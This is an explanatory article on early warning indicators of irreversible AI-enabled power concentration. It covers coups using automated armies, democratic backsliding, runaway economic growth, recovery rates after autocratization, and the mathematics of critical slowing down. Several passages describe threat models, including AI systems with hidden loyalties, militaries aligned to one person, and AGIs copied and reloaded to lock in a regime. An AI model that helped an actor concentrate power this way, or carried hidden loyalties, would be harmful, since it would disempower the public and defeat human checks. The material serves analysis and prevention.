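# Early warning indicators of irreversible AI-enabled power concentration

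## What would be warned about, and what counts as a warning

Early warning indicators of irreversible AI-enabled power concentration are measurable signs that artificial intelligence is helping a person or small group gain lasting control over a society, observed while others can still prevent it. The idea comes from fields that have used such warnings for longer. Ecologists look for signs that a lake is about to change abruptly, central banks track credit growth, and political scientists estimate which governments are likely to fall to a coup. The indicators for AI are mostly proposals. No society has yet undergone this kind of power concentration, so every claim about how well they would work is based on indirect evidence.

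Stead and Hobbs give a precise definition of extreme power concentration in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). It is a situation in which AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", and in which the resulting order sustains itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. This power may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).

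The definition has three parts, all of which must hold. First, AI must enable the actor to acquire power. The actor could do this with sole access to the best models, with control of the chips and data centres that run them, or by combining widely available AI with some other advantage, such as a government's large security service. Second, the actor must then use that power to disempower most people, for example by overriding elections, taking over the income that used to go to workers, or imposing surveillance and censorship. Third, the arrangement must become entrenched, perhaps because machines have replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler used to need.

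Ordinary monopoly usually stops at the first part. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, on Stead and Hobbs's figures, but its customers, its rivals and several governments can still act against it. Inequality on today's scale also falls short, severe as it is. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, counts over 800 million people living on less than $3 a day and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. Yet electoral democracies are still home to more than two billion people, even the largest economy takes in no more than a quarter of world income, and every company's share is below 1%. (Walmart, the largest by revenue, comes to about 0.6%, and even that flatters it, since revenue includes the cost of goods that other firms made.)

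Existing dictatorships are the closest parallel to irreversible AI-enabled power concentration. They disempower nearly everyone they rule, and some have done so for generations. But they can end when dictators die, their generals desert them or foreign powers defeat them. A dictatorship would meet the definition if AI prevented it from ending in any of these ways.

A measure of concentration therefore covers only part of what needs measuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction fail. Indicators that tracked market shares but left out courts, elections and armies would miss most of the event.

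Irreversible AI-enabled power concentration has no observed frequency, so the published probabilities are opinions, and they cover different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. The experts put the chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% if governments and organisations carried on as before, and at 11% if they took cost-effective precautions. These figures cover more than irreversible power concentration, because the category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

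*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a narrower estimate: about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Tom Davidson, who has written on AI-enabled coups, guessed in a Future of Life Institute Podcast episode, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), that the risk of such a coup in the United States over the next 30 years is around 10%, compared with perhaps 2% from existing political trends without AI. A useful indicator would provide checkable reasons to raise or lower guesses like these.

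### Three routes

The fastest route is a sudden seizure of power. Coups have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems do much of an army's work, whoever controls the systems may need very few people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the military systems, and leaders already in office as possible culprits. Very small forces have carried out coups without AI. Hadshar cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and explains that plotters can win by keeping other units from intervening. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a coup in one country would still leave the rest of the world outside the plotters' control. This route is hard to warn about because plotters keep their preparations secret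 and the visible part may last only a day.

An elected government can also dismantle the checks on its own power one at a time. It may fill the courts with loyalists, pressure broadcasters and rewrite the election rules, claiming legal authority at every step. Political scientists call such a sustained decline autocratization. Democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship, but some do. Hadshar describes the line between backsliding and a coup by the executive as "blurry and political". AI could make the slide easier by giving a government cheap mass surveillance and a civil service that does not object. In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company.

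Elections might continue while power concentrates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Hadshar described voters choosing whichever candidate offers the best handouts while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without anyone plotting it. It says economies and states have served people largely because they needed people's work and participation, and that this need fades as machines become more competitive. This scenario can end with no human in charge, which falls outside Stead and Hobbs's definition, but many of the early symptoms would be the same.

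The third route is economic dominance by a country or a company. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out the mechanism. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. Once AI can do the work of people, however, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. In the simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has reached size

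Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after time t, where k is a constant that sets the pace. Take two economies of 60 and 40 units that do not trade. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller has reached only 100, and the leader's share of the total has gone from 60% to 86%.

Trade changes the result, because the smaller economies can pool their output and grow as one bloc. A single country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. It also has to keep its technology to itself. Davidson, who wrote the piece, regards the difficulty of doing this as the most serious objection, because laggards copy, spies steal, and the leader's own companies want to sell abroad. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. He considers dominance by one company less likely than dominance by a country, though still "strikingly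 plausible". A company would also have to get past its own government, which is the main reason nonplus assigns only about 8% to routes that involve a company's leaders alone.

These routes can reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and a captured government can direct wealth to its friends. Hadshar adds another process, in which people become less able to understand what is happening and to coordinate against it, whether through official secrecy, biased AI advisers or manipulation campaigns. This process is a particular concern for early warning because it would damage the information that warnings depend on.

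### What makes an indicator a warning

An indicator is any quantity or event that people track because they think it bears on the risk. The term is loose, and it is easy to produce a list. Asked on the Future of Life Institute Podcast what one could measure to predict an AI-enabled coup, Davidson said he had no "amazing answer" and then named a good many candidates. Among them were:

- the gap in capability between the top AI companies, and between them and freely available models;
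- how widely companies share their best systems, with the public or at least with several trusted institutions;
- the revenues and net worth of AI companies;
- how far AI has taken over government and military work, and how firmly safeguards stop those systems from breaking the law;
- how much legislators, judges and the public can see of the ways companies and the executive use dangerous capabilities;
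- the standard measures of democratic health, along with censorship and surveillance.

All of these are worth knowing, but whether any of them would give warning depends first on timing. Some signs precede an event and others accompany it. If a president ignores a court ruling and faces no consequences, that may be an early sign of a takeover or the takeover itself. Reporting delays make the order harder to establish. A yearly democracy index published in March describes the previous year, so a decline may already be over by the time it appears in the index. An indicator can track an event perfectly and still come too late to be useful as a warning.

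Slow structural conditions, which make an event more likely, also differ from the triggers that set it off. An army's dependence on software from one supplier is a structural condition, while a disputed election, a war or a sudden breakthrough in one laboratory could be a trigger. Structural conditions can help identify the countries at risk years ahead, but they may persist for decades with no event, so they are poor predictors of when one will happen. Triggers are better predictors of timing, but they leave almost no time to act. Most triggers also pass without consequence, since disputed elections are much more common than successful coups.

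In the technical sense, early warning signals are statistical patterns in a system's own fluctuations, such as rising variance, that should, in theory, appear before certain sudden changes. Analysts use them to try to estimate when such a change will happen. This requires a long series of frequent measurements from a system to which the theory applies, but not a list of possible triggers.

Power in Weber's sense becomes visible when somebody resists it. Researchers usually cannot arrange that, so they may be tempted to count resources instead. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work in political science to list this among the common mistakes in measuring power, along with reducing it to a single number and starting from an incomplete idea of what it is. The paper reports finding no existing index designed to track shifts in power due to AI.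 It proposes one that would combine an actor's resources, the means by which it can use them, and the scope and degree of its influence over others. The paper contributes the concept and leaves the choice of indicators to a later panel of experts, so the index has no record of performance to examine.

### Hits, false alarms and lead time

Researchers can score warnings against events that have already happened. Suppose an index of political danger runs from 0 to 100 and covers 1,000 country-years (one country in one year), 20 of which were followed by a breakdown of democracy within two years. An analyst who issues a warning whenever the index passes some threshold might get the results below. The counts are invented.

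| Alarm threshold | Alarms before the 20 breakdowns | Alarms in the 980 uneventful cases | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 49 | 40% | 5% |
| 60 | 14 | 196 | 70% | 20% |
| 40 | 18 | 490 | 90% | 50% |

The hit rate is the share of real events that an alarm preceded. At a threshold of 60, it is 14 out of 20. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful cases in which the alarm went off anyway, here 196 out of 980. The base rate is how often the event happens across all cases, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. It isn't used to calculate the other two rates, but it strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. At this threshold, 196 of the 210 alarms are false because uneventful cases outnumber breakdowns by 49 to 1.

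Lowering the threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. A worthless indicator gives a diagonal line, since its alarms are as frequent in quiet cases as before events, while a good one gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner. Researchers often report the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a worthless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the three points in the table to each other and to the bottom left and top right corners gives an area of about 0.81. This means that the index would be higher in a randomly chosen pre-breakdown case than in a randomly chosen uneventful one about 81% of the time.

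The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a missed event would do compared with a false alarm, which the curve does not show. An irreversible event seems to justify a low threshold, but only if the response to each alarm is limited enough to repeat. For example, a government can order an extra audit of its military software every year, but it cannot shut down an industry that often.

The curve also doesn't show the lead time, which is the interval between the alarm and the event. In the example, an alarm 23 months ahead and an alarm one week ahead both count as hits. For extreme power concentration, the relevant interval is shorter because it ends at the point of no return, after which no available action would restore a wider spread of power. That point may come well before anyone recognises the outcome.

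Researchers have no past cases of extreme power concentration on which to test an indicator. They could calculate a false alarm rate from the societies in which it hasn't happened so far, but the hit rate would be zero divided by zero. They have to estimate the hit rate from events that partly resemble such a concentration of power, such as coups, democratic breakdowns, financial crashes and collapsing ecosystems, and then argue that the resemblance is close enough.

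An empty column also makes it easy to mistake a trend for a warning. The capabilities of AI systems and the revenues of their developers could rise for years on the way to a dictatorship, but they could rise just as fast in a world where power stays widely spread, so the rise alone would not distinguish the two outcomes. To count as a warning, an indicator must change early enough to leave time for action, and differently enough from how it changes when power stays widely spread.

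## When a concentration of power can no longer be reversed

To judge whether a concentration of power can still be reversed, someone has to decide whose actions count, how long they may take and how much harm they may do. A foreign invasion could remove almost any dictator, but most people would refuse a remedy that killed a tenth of the population. One that took eighty years would come too late for nearly everyone who wanted it.

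Irreversibility comes in degrees. A concentration of power is irreversible in the strict sense if nobody could ever undo it, whatever they sacrificed. It is irreversible in the practical sense if nobody could undo it within a generation with sacrifices people would accept. Communist rule in Russia began in 1917 and collapsed in 1991, so it was never irreversible in the strict sense, but a Russian who was twenty when it began would most likely have died before it ended. Ecologists often use the practical sense. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) describes some abrupt changes as impossible to reverse on the time scales that matter for policy, which leaves open what might happen over millennia.

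Irreversibility in the strict sense is hard to measure. A recovery would disprove it, but no amount of waiting can prove it, because a regime that has lasted a century may still fall next year. The practical sense at least allows comparison with past cases.

Writers on AI often use the term "lock-in" for the more extreme cases. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the risk, reserves it for features of the world that stay stable for centuries or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), objects to defining it as a state that nobody can leave, because rulers who could give up power but never choose to would produce the same result. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run fate drops sharply. This makes lock-in a matter of probability,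 with no sharp boundary, and means that a society could become locked in well before anything visibly changed.

### Why repair takes more than damage

A system shows hysteresis when undoing a change takes more than returning conditions to where they were when the change happened. For example, according to figures that Rocha and colleagues cite, forest turns into savanna when yearly rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres, but savanna turns back into forest only when rainfall rises to about 2,000. If rainfall falls from 1,800 to 1,400 for long enough and then returns to 1,800, the forest doesn't come back.

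Something similar happened in Polish politics. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the Law and Justice party, which won power in 2015, let a minister hire and fire the heads of public broadcasters. The party also refused to recognise judges the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, and replaced them with loyalists. After the party lost power in 2023, the tribunal obstructed the new government's attempts to make the media less partisan. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, resisted bills to overhaul the tribunal, and in June 2025 another candidate backed by the party won the presidency.

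A parliamentary majority and a friendly president had been enough to capture the court. The new government had a majority but no friendly president, and it also faced a hostile court. It could have ignored the rules and purged the loyalists, but that would have weakened the respect for law it was trying to restore.

Even if voters remove a government that has captured institutions, its successors may like the powers they inherit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that leaders who follow a backsliding government take over unusually strong offices. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed the prime minister and tried to install Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president he had defeated in 2015. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

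### How often democracy has recovered

The most systematic evidence comes from Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, which they published in revised form in 2025. They looked for what they now call U-turns, in which a country becomes substantially less democratic and then soon becomes substantially more so. Their measure is the Electoral Democracy Index, a score from 0 to 1 compiled by V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. (How far such scores depend on experts' judgement is a matter of dispute.)

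An episode of decline starts when the score drops by at least 0.01 in one year, and the total drop must be at least 0.10. The episode ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a year or by 0.10 over five years, or when it stays almost flat for five years. If a recovery of similar minimum size begins within five years of the decline ending, the two count as a U-turn.

In the 2024 version, 98 of the 204 declines in democracy that ended between 1900 and 2022 (48%) became U-turns. Nord (2025) reports 102 of 198 (52%), using data to 2023. In the published article, Nord and colleagues report that the share was 73% over the last 30 years. Of the 102 U-turns, 70 returned the country to roughly its earlier level of democracy and 22 left it more democratic than before.

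These rates are weak evidence about strict irreversibility, because the five-year limit excludes many dictatorships that eventually ended. Argentina's last military regime took power in 1976 and gave way to an elected government in 1983, but this doesn't count as a U-turn because six years passed between decline and recovery. On the other hand, the recent rate probably overstates how often declines reverse. A sharp recovery ends an episode at once, while a decline that settles into stable autocracy counts as finished only after five flat years. The 2024 version counted 32 reversals among the 46 declines that had finished since 1994, but another 40 declines were still under way at the end of 2022. Including them would put the eventual share of reversals anywhere from 37%, if none of the 40 reversed, to 84%, if all of them did.

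Recovery was also slower than decline. The average U-turn in the 2024 version had 2.9 years of decline, 2.4 years with little change and 3.7 years of recovery. Nearly all the countries that made a U-turn passed through a period of autocracy, including 39 of the 44 that had started as democracies, so losing democracy did not by itself make the decline irreversible.

How long a decline lasts seems to matter more. V-Dem reports that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has regained its earlier democratic level after a decline lasting more than ten years. This may be because time helps rulers consolidate their position, or because rulers who last ten years were stronger from the start.

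Bianchi and colleagues have published the main criticism of the optimistic reading. Of the 68 cases in the 2024 data that returned to about their starting level, 36 began and ended as non-democracies. The critics then examined the 21 cases since 1994 in which a country went from democracy to autocracy and back. Five had completed their recovery only in 2022, when the data end, so it was too early to judge them. Of the other 16, only Mali and Malawi held their recovered level for five years, and both had stopped being democratic by the sixth.

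Zambia illustrates the disagreement. President Edgar Lungu's government became steadily more authoritarian before it lost the 2021 election to Hakainde Hichilema. Nord and colleagues present this as a turnaround, while Bianchi and colleagues point out that Hichilema's government later obstructed opposition parties and became intolerant of dissent.

The criticism weakens the claim that democracies are resilient, but it does much less to show that autocracy is permanent, because a country that moves back and forth between the two has not fixed power in anyone's hands. Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, which uses data on 202 countries, also finds that autocracies' apparently greater durability largely disappears after allowing for the historical make-up of the sample. Historically, both democratic recoveries and dictatorships have often been temporary.

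### How AI could close the exits

Stead and Hobbs list five ways AI could make concentrated power last, most of which would block a method people have used to end it before. One is "unitary leadership". Rulers have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might organise a coup, and company heads have depended on boards and executives. If AI systems carried out a leader's instructions directly, the leader could ignore or dismiss these people.

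Workers can strike, soldiers can desert, and officials can deliberately delay paperwork. They would lose this leverage if machines replaced them. *How to make the future better* predicts that human labour would become worthless soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work. If so, a general strike would do the government little harm. The paper adds that the military could in principle be aligned to a single person.

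Pressure from outside could also fail. In the past, governments have lost wars and companies have lost customers to better products. But a leader in AI might use its best systems to develop still better ones, pulling further ahead until no rival could threaten it. This matters for interpreting the historical record, because some of the U-turns followed the defeat of an occupying power. Denmark, for example, regained its democracy after the Second World War because other countries were strong enough to beat Germany.

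Even an unchallenged ruler eventually dies, and later generations have different ideas. AI systems with fixed values could keep a regime from changing even then. Forethought describes how a dominant power might preserve a constitution indefinitely by training an AGI to enforce it, giving the AGI control over the police and army, and storing copies of the AGI in several places. The regime could reload the original version from time to time to check whether its successors had drifted from their purpose. MacAskill also imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself in the 1950s and using them to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime would have no succession crisis and no disloyal generals, assuming the copies kept agreeing with one another.

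Technological dependence can make removing someone from power more harmful without making it impossible. Suppose one company's AI runs a country's hospitals, payments and electricity grid, and nobody remembers how to run them without it. The government could still order the company to shut down, but that would shut down the hospitals too, so it would probably negotiate instead.

A concentration of power can become permanent even if it isn't at first. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can influence the long-term future by affecting how distributions of power become locked in, as well as by preventing extinction. In a summary of that work, they describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways to stay for another twenty, and obtains AGI during those twenty years. They judge, without a record of past cases to draw on, that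 some kind of lock-in during the coming century is at least as likely as human extinction.

A little arithmetic shows when temporary power could become permanent. If hₙ is the chance that a ruler falls during decade n, having survived until then, the chance of surviving N decades is

S(N) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

If a ruler has a constant 40% risk of losing power each decade, the chance of lasting a century is only 0.6%, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. If the risk instead starts at 40% and halves every decade, the chance of never losing power is about 39%. These rates are invented, but they show that a dictatorship can be insecure at the start and still have a chance of lasting forever, provided its risk of losing power falls fast enough.

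### Do past recovery rates carry over?

The case for setting aside the historical record has four premises:

1. Past concentrations of power broke up largely because rulers needed many people's cooperation and some of those people withdrew it.
2. AI will be able to do the work for which rulers needed them.
3. The AI systems will obey the ruler and continue to do so.
4. The remaining exits, such as death, foreign defeat and serious mistakes, will not make up for the loss.

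If all four hold, power that rests on AI should be much harder to dislodge than power that rests on people.

There is good evidence that reversing a concentration of power usually takes cooperation. V-Dem attributes most of the recent U-turns away from autocracy to combinations of courts, elections, opposition parties, civil society and mass protest, all of which depend on people agreeing to take part. An election removes a president only if officials count the votes and the police don't arrest the winner. Cooperation does not explain every case, since some countries recovered after foreign intervention, and others after autocrats called referendums that they wrongly expected to win.

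Any claim that AI can replace the people a ruler needs is a forecast, and it may be true for some jobs but not others. A ruler could do without millions of workers and still need a few hundred engineers. Reversibility then depends on whether the people who remain could stop the government and coordinate without detection.

Even an AI system that can run an army may not reliably do what its owner wants, and others may be able to tamper with it. Stead and Hobbs include hacking and hidden loyalties among the ways an actor could seize power suddenly, and a dictator's opponents could use the same methods. Automation might therefore replace the risk of mutiny with the risk of losing control of the whole army at once.

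The claim that nothing else would be enough to reverse a concentration of power is easiest to defend when a single power dominates the world. A dictator in one country would still have foreign enemies and would eventually die unless technology prevented it. Mistakes are harder to rule out. MacAskill expects advanced technology to reduce them, but a powerful system that faithfully carried out a bad order could make the consequences worse.

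Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that 52% would be too high an estimate of the recovery rate for a fully automated dictatorship, not what the rate would be. It applies much less to a government that has automated its tax office but still needs human police. AI could also help opposition groups organise, which would raise the rate.

### The dictator's army and the leaked model

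To isolate the effect of automation, suppose a dictator loses an election, refuses to leave and orders the army to clear protesters from the capital. Twenty commanders must pass on the order. Each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop the operation. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all twenty comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Now give the same dictator an automated army that needs the cooperation of only two people, who are just as likely to refuse. The order succeeds about 90% of the time. The dictator is no more popular and has the same foreign enemies. The difference comes entirely from having fewer people who can say no. (Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may encourage more. This makes the loss of a large human army even more important.)

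But the result depends on which orders the machines accept. If their software reliably refuses illegal commands, the dictator would be better off with human soldiers, at least until someone changes the software. The concentration of power could also still end when the dictator dies, since rivals may fight over the access codes if the dictator has not arranged for a successor to inherit them.

In the second case, a company has an AI model far ahead of all others. Someone steals the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run the model) and posts them online. If the company's power came from having the only copy, it could lose that power within days.

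If the company's lead came from hardware, a leak of its model would achieve less. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A rival with a tenth of the company's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies of the leaked model. The company would also keep its staff and its unfinished successor model, although rivals could use the leaked model to speed up their own research.

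The effect of a leak could also depend on when it happens. If the model leaks while the company is only selling software, customers can move to a competitor that runs it, and the company would lose its dominance. A leak five years later, when the company's systems already control the country's weapons and payments, might barely affect the company. Its opponents would have the model but not the weapons, the bank records or the authority to issue commands.

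### What a ruler would still need

The most concrete reply to the lock-in argument is that machines need supplies. According to Stead and Hobbs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A dictator outside Taiwan who no longer needed soldiers would still need replacement chips, electricity, spare parts, and people or robots to maintain the data centres. Foreign governments could restrict the supply of chips, and workers at home might be able to cut the power.

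An embargo on AI chips could constrain a ruler who depends on imports, but it would work more slowly than a mutiny. Soldiers can bring down a government in a night, while an embargo takes effect as old hardware fails or falls behind. A ruler who expected one could stockpile chips and build factories. The supplier might also be unwilling to stop selling because it wants the money or fears an attack.

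Another obstacle is that power takes several forms. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political forms, and notes that these tend to be surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official, for example, may find it hard to become rich or famous. By the same reasoning, someone who controlled an automated army might still need banks to finance it and a public willing to accept its orders. However, people can convert one form of power into another, and someone with an army is unusually well placed to coerce banks.

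These dependencies give other people leverage only while those people control something the ruler cannot seize or replace. Foreign chip factories may provide leverage over a dictator in a medium-sized country for decades, but a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign suppliers.

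## Why systems near a tipping point recover more slowly

A system with hysteresis can look healthy until shortly before it collapses. A forest that turns into savanna when rainfall drops to 1,500 millimetres is still a forest at 1,600. Rainfall is the control parameter, the slowly changing outside condition that pushes the system towards a tipping point. The value at which a system tips is rarely known in advance.

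As a system approaches certain tipping points, it takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, even if its average condition barely changes. In the theory of early warning signals, this is called critical slowing down, and it can indicate that a tipping point is near. Nobody knows whether a society that is losing its checks on power behaves like this, but the theory is exact enough to show what would have to be true if it did.

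### A ball in a valley

A system with a tipping point is like a ball resting at the bottom of a valley, with a ridge on one side and another valley beyond it. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and the slopes represent the feedbacks that push it back after a disturbance. Strong drag keeps the ball from overshooting the bottom as it returns. In a steep valley, it returns quickly.

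Now suppose outside conditions slowly flatten the valley and lower the ridge. The ball still rests at the bottom, but it takes longer to come back after each nudge because the slope is gentler. Eventually the ridge disappears and the ball rolls into the next valley.

The most direct test of recovery speed would be to disturb the system slightly and time its return. Ecologists can do this with a tank of algae, but it would be irresponsible to deliberately disturb a country's constitutional system. Researchers therefore usually study how a system fluctuates under the disturbances that happen anyway.

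### The fold model

The simplest equation with this kind of tipping point is

dx/dt = λ − x²

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and λ is the control parameter. The system is at rest when x² = λ, so at x = √λ and x = −√λ. If x is slightly above √λ, x² is larger than λ and x falls back, and if x is slightly below √λ, it rises back. So √λ is the bottom of the valley. At −√λ, any small push sends x further away, so this is the top of the ridge.

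As λ falls, the two equilibrium points move towards each other. They meet at λ = 0 and vanish. When λ is below zero, the system has no equilibrium, and x keeps falling. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

To find how fast the system recovers, let u be its distance from the stable state, so that x = √λ + u. Then

du/dt = λ − (√λ + u)² = −2√λ·u − u²

If u is small, u² is much smaller and can be ignored. This leaves du/dt ≈ −ku, where k = 2√λ is the recovery rate. The solution is u(t) = u₀e^(−kt), the same law as radioactive decay, so the system gets halfway back in time 0.69/k. Reducing λ from 0.25 to 0.0025 lowers k from 1 to 0.1 and lengthens this time from 0.69 to 6.9 units.

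Near a fold, this slowing doesn't depend on the particular equation. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds it in a model with a second stable state, dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ, where φ is the control parameter. The recovery rate is 3x² − 1, which falls to zero when the stable state reaches x ≈ 0.58.

Because k = 2√λ, when λ falls at a steady rate, the recovery rate k falls slowly at first and fastest just before the tipping point, which makes early warning harder. Suppose λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.01 a year, so that the system reaches the tipping point after 25 years. The recovery rate takes almost 19 years to halve, then falls to zero in the last six.

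### What random disturbances add

Suppose random pushes hit the system all the time, and their sum over any short interval dt has an average of zero and a variance of σ²dt, where σ measures how strong the pushes are. Let V be the variance of u, meaning the average squared distance from the stable state.

Two things happen to V in each interval. The pull of the valley shrinks every deviation by a factor of 1 − k·dt, which reduces the variance by about 2kV·dt. The new pushes add σ²dt. The variance settles where the loss equals the gain, at 2kV = σ², so

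V = σ²/(2k)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each value in a series resembles the value before it. After an interval Δt, a deviation has shrunk to e^(−kΔt) of its size, and the pushes that arrived in the meantime have nothing to do with where it started. The correlation between one measurement and the next is therefore

ρ = e^(−kΔt)

These are standard results for what mathematicians call an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, and *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the same pair of formulas in slightly different notation. With σ = 1 and Δt = 1, they produce these values:

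| Control parameter λ | Recovery rate k | Time to recover halfway | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |

Setting σ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but disturbances that strong would tip the actual fold model long before the last row. In that row the ridge is only 0.1 from the stable state, while a typical deviation would be √5, or about 2.2. With σ = 0.01, a typical deviation there is about 0.02, which usually leaves the system in its valley. The variance still rises tenfold, from 0.00005 to 0.0005, and the autocorrelations stay the same because σ doesn't appear in their formula.

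If the disturbances double in strength, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers just as fast. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, note that researchers often report variance together with autocorrelation for this reason. A rise in both is better evidence of slowing than a rise in variance alone.

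The discarded term −u² weakens the pull on the side facing the ridge and strengthens it on the other. Deviations towards the ridge therefore last longer, and the fluctuations become lopsided. Some researchers track this skewness as a third signal.

### From magnets to lakes

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea of critical slowing down to Van Hove's work on magnets near the Curie point, the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and to Landau and Khalatnikov's theory of how materials relax near such transitions. In 1984 Wissel applied the idea to simple dynamical models, including fold models.

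The analogy with physics is loose because a magnet loses its magnetism continuously as it warms, whereas a collapsing ecosystem jumps to a different state. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes compare the fold to the limit of a metastable state, such as a liquid heated past its boiling point that has not yet begun to boil. Recovery does slow at that limit, but a disturbance often triggers the jump before the system gets there.

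For two decades few people tried to use slowing down as a warning. Held and Kleinen applied it to a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation in 2004, and Carpenter and Brock showed in 2006 that rising variance could precede the collapse of a modelled lake. In a 2009 *Nature* review, reprinted in Dakos's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011), Marten Scheffer and nine colleagues argued that lakes, climates, brains and financial markets might all show the same symptoms before a sudden change, because the mathematics near a fold is the same whatever the system is made of. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues found 887 publications on such warnings from 2004 to early 2023, compared with 11 in the previous four decades.

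The theory's claimed generality makes it attractive for studying politics, where nobody has a reliable equation for how institutions fail. But according to the 2009 review, the signals can help to judge whether a critical transition is becoming more likely only if there is already some independent reason to suspect one.

### How to look for the signals

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the usual procedure and tried it on a simulated plant population under grazing. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps and analysed only the data from before the population collapsed at about step 970.

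The analyst starts by removing the trend. As λ falls in the fold model, the stable state moves from 0.5 towards zero, and drift alone gives a series high variance and autocorrelation. Dakos and colleagues smoothed the data by replacing each point with a weighted average of its neighbours, then subtracted the smoothed curve from the original data.

They then calculated the autocorrelation in a moving window of 485 observations, half of the series. The first window covered observations 1 to 485, the second covered 2 to 486, and so on up to the collapse. This produced a series of autocorrelations, one for each window. They did the same for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

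To judge whether the new series was rising, they used Kendall's tau. This compares every pair of values and asks whether the later one is higher:

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

For example, the values 0.30, 0.35, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.46 form ten pairs. Nine rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. τ ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. For the autocorrelation in the simulation, τ was 0.94.

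Finally, they checked how often chance would produce such a trend. They fitted a simple statistical model with no tipping point to the detrended data, used it to generate 1,000 artificial series, and analyzed each in the same way. At most about one in a thousand had as strong a rise in autocorrelation. About 7% had as strong a rise in standard deviation, so that rise would not be significant at the conventional 5% level, even though the researchers had built the collapse into the simulation.

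### Choices that change the answer

The smoothing curve is one source of error. If it averages over too few neighbouring points, it follows the fluctuations, and subtracting it removes what the analyst wants to measure. In the grazing simulation, narrow smoothing made the standard deviation appear to fall as the collapse approached. If the curve averages over too many points, some of the trend remains in the data and can be mistaken for slowing down.

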